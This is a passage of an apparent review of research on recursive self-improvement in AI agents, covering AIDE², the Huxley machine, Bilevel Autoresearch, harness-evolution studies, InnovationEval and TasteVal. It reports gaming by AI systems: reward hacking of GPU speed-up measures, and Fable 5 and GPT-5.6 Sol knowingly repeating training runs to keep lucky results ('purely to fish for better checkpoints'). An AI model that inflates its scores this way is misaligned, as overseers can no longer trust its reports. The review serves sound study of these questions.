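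CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, where a clade is an agent and its descendants. For example, agent A might pass 30 of 60 tests while its two offspring pass 20 and 22. Agent B passes 24, and its offspring pass 33 and 36. Although A scores higher than B, B's clade passes 52% of its tests, compared with 40% for A's, so the Huxley machine would usually build on B. It chooses parents partly at random, so an agent with few results can still be chosen. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

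On two benchmarks, the measures that earlier systems used to pick parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with an agent's long-term productivity, compared with 0.63 and 0.78 for the clade measure. Some advantage is expected because the clade measure already uses descendants' results. Still, the low correlations for the earlier measures cast doubt on the assumption that an agent with a good task score is also good at making improvements.

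The Huxley machine reached 56.7% on SWE-bench. Of the Darwin machine and SICA, another self-editing agent, one reached 50.0% and the other 53.3%. These scores match 34, 30 and 32 tasks out of 60, so if the test had 60 tasks, the lead is only two. The saving in computation is more impressive, since the Huxley machine used 2.38 times fewer processor hours.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a system that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate of CMP works, because the true CMP concerns the best descendant an agent will ever have, while the estimate averages over the descendants it has now.

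When agents produce offspring by editing their own code, an agent's descendants may do well because that agent edits skillfully or because its code is a good starting point. The descendants' results don't separate these two causes. Choosing parents by those results works in either case, but only skillful editing could make gains compound.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco AI, the company that developed AIDE, has tested this directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer research agent edits the code of an inner one. The inner agent then works on a set of machine-learning, algorithm and scaffold problems, with a fixed dollar budget for each. It is graded by the average score of its solutions on data it never sees, and the system keeps a rewrite only if that grade beats the best so far.

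AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749.

Seven acceptances are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. If all 100 agents had been equally good and their grades had differed only by luck, agent number n would still have set a new best with probability 1/n. The expected number of acceptances would be

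$$\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{100} \approx 4.2$$

Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over the three runs was 4.3.

The tests on outside benchmarks are much better evidence that the rewrites helped. On four benchmarks not used in selection, the version from step 85 beat the starting agent and matched or beat Weco's production agent. One benchmark was weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The improvement was not steady, since the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

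The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", instead of searching greedily. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It gives the model a short summary of the search rather than the full history, which makes prompts up to about 50 times shorter, so the agent can take more steps for the same cost. A saving that large is hard to repeat, which is one reason to expect such gains to slow down.

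Another change repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one of them crashed. The repair was legitimate, but some of the rise in the grade may come from it rather than from better research. The repair can't explain the results on the outside benchmarks.

The final agent also cheated less than the starting one, although the grade didn't measure cheating. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write fast GPU code, then checked whether the measured speed-up carried over to real training. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. There were only 38 test cases, so the difference between the final and production agents is about three cases.

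None of this tests compounding, because the outer agent, which did all the editing, never changed during the eight days. It was always the production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next edit.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call the *ignition test*. They took the version from step 47 as the starting program and let two outer agents improve it for 50 steps, with three runs each. The outer agents were the production agent and the step-47 version itself.

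| Outer agent | Average final grade | Steps to approach its final level |
|---|---|---|
| Version from step 47 | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Production agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

The self-improved agent may have been faster, but it didn't reach a better result. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and more runs would be very expensive. Both averages are also close to the 0.778 that the original run reached after a similar number of total steps, so there is no sign of acceleration.

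### Rewriting the search code of autoresearch

*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) applies a similar idea to Karpathy's training task by adding two outer levels to the loop. All three levels run on the same DeepSeek model. One outer level reviews the results every five experiments, stops the agent from changing settings that haven't helped and suggests neglected ones. The other reads the loop's code after experiments 10 and 20, looks for weaknesses in how the loop searches and writes new search code.

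Each run had 30 five-minute experiments. The table gives the change in `val_bpb` from a starting score of about 1.1. A more negative change is better.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| With advice on settings | −0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| With new search code | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 |
| With both | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 |

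Qu and Lu report a fivefold improvement in the average, from −0.009 to −0.045. But only four of the six runs with new search code made large gains, and the other two did no better than the plain loop. No run without new search code gained more than 0.011. If the new code made no difference, all four large gains would fall among the six runs that had it only about 3% of the time.

The new code included tabu search, an established method that forbids recently tried moves. Qu and Lu suggest that it helped by stopping the model from repeatedly making the same proposals. If so, a simple rule against repetition might have worked as well, but they didn't test one. The outer levels also used extra model calls that the comparison doesn't include, though writing the new search code took only eight calls per run.

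The experiment shows that an agent can improve a search procedure, at least when the original procedure is weak. It doesn't show compounding, because the code that writes the new search procedures never changes. *Hyperagents*, another 2026 system, makes that code editable too, according to Ganesan.

### Better scaffolds or more attempts

Evolving a scaffold requires running it on the same tasks many times. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether those attempts would be better used to solve the tasks directly. They tested three models on 89 command-line tasks and gave every method five attempts per task. For evolution, they used Lin and colleagues' method without the component that looks for ideas outside the loop.

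The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models. When tests were available, the methods had access to each attempt's pass-or-fail result.

| Method | No tests | Tests, one attempt counts | Tests, any of five counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
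| Scaffold evolved on all the tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Evolving a shared scaffold did worse than five independent attempts in every column. Without tests, it scored 0.8 points lower than leaving the scaffold alone, a difference that could easily be noise. With tests, its best result came from counting all five attempts, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain came from trying repeatedly.

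The comparison with tests somewhat favors independent attempts, because that method checks all five attempts against the tests and submits one that passes, while a user with a new task often has no such tests. Evolving a scaffold also takes five attempts per task only once, and afterwards the scaffold can handle each new task in one attempt. That advantage depends on the scaffold working on new tasks, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues found only limited improvement on tasks held out from the search.

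Five rounds may also be too few. In *Position* (2026), which argues that agents should keep evolving after deployment, the A-Evolve system kept improving over 12 steps of ten task attempts each, while a simpler method soon levelled off. Using a larger model as the improver also produced better results. This makes it plausible that gains could compound if a loop improved its own improver, but the better improver in that experiment was a larger model, not a product of the loop.

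Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a setting where evolution did help. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, revising the scaffold for each game scored 80% higher than revising only the attempts, with the same budget. On another set of games, the advantage was 11%. They attribute this to the nature of the games, which are hard, differ from the model's training data and give a lot of feedback during play. The original scaffold could already solve many of the command-line tasks, which left less room for improvement.

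AIDE² answers some of these objections, since every agent had the same budget per task and the gains carried over to outside benchmarks. A comparison with an agent that used its budget only for independent attempts would also have been useful.

### A self-improvement loop that changed nothing

The Infinity Machine has a second loop in which it can improve itself by editing its own prompts, tools and notes. A protected program accepts an edit only if the edited agent performs at least as well as before and costs at most 1.5 times as much to run. In October 2026, the system produced four results that beat published records in quantum information. Model use for its first 14 problems cost about $171. Ganesan reports that the unmodified agent made every discovery.

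The self-improvement loop tested only one edit. After reviewing 16 earlier runs, the system wrote itself four pieces of advice, such as not to repeat failed searches. With the advice, its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on another. The cost doubled, so the protected program rejected the edit.

These results provide little evidence either for or against self-improvement. The gain was within the noise, and the second set of tasks couldn't have shown any improvement because the original agent already had a perfect score. Ganesan made the changes that did matter by rewriting the search strategies and updating the notes between sessions.

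### Can agents discover new training methods?

Improving an agent's scaffold brings only limited gains if the underlying model stays the same. Faster compounding would probably require agents to find new ways of training models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of this ability developed by the research group Epoch AI. The agent has to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen.

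The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each developed a method with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but slowed training considerably. With equal training time, the part of it that followed the rules achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Sol's method also seemed to rely on techniques that Sol already knew.

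Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. The transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". They were deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. A loop that accepted such results would build on methods that don't work.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing an idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. They tested agents on only one paper's discovery, so their results don't establish a general success rate.

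*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favorable result. It tests how well a model designs experiments for a given research problem. The model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. On eight tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

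This is consistent with InnovationEval, because TasteVal supplies both the problem and a reliable coder, while the agent must do everything in InnovationEval. An agent could be good at choosing the next experiment and still fail to carry out a whole project.

TasteVal also found that the computing advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This does not show that gains are compounding, because the models' final scores still double only about every 14.6 months.

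Both trends can hold if returns diminish within each run. In AIRA2, switching to Gemini 3.1 cut the time needed to reach a rank of about 72 by a factor of eight, but added only seven points after 72 hours. When the score barely rises with more computing time, even a small gain in score corresponds to a large saving in time.

The leading laboratories report growing use of agents in research, but not yet a self-sustaining loop. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI says that humans are "still central to AI development". These success rates are for separate tasks, so they don't measure whether the agents' work makes the next generation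 of agents better at research.
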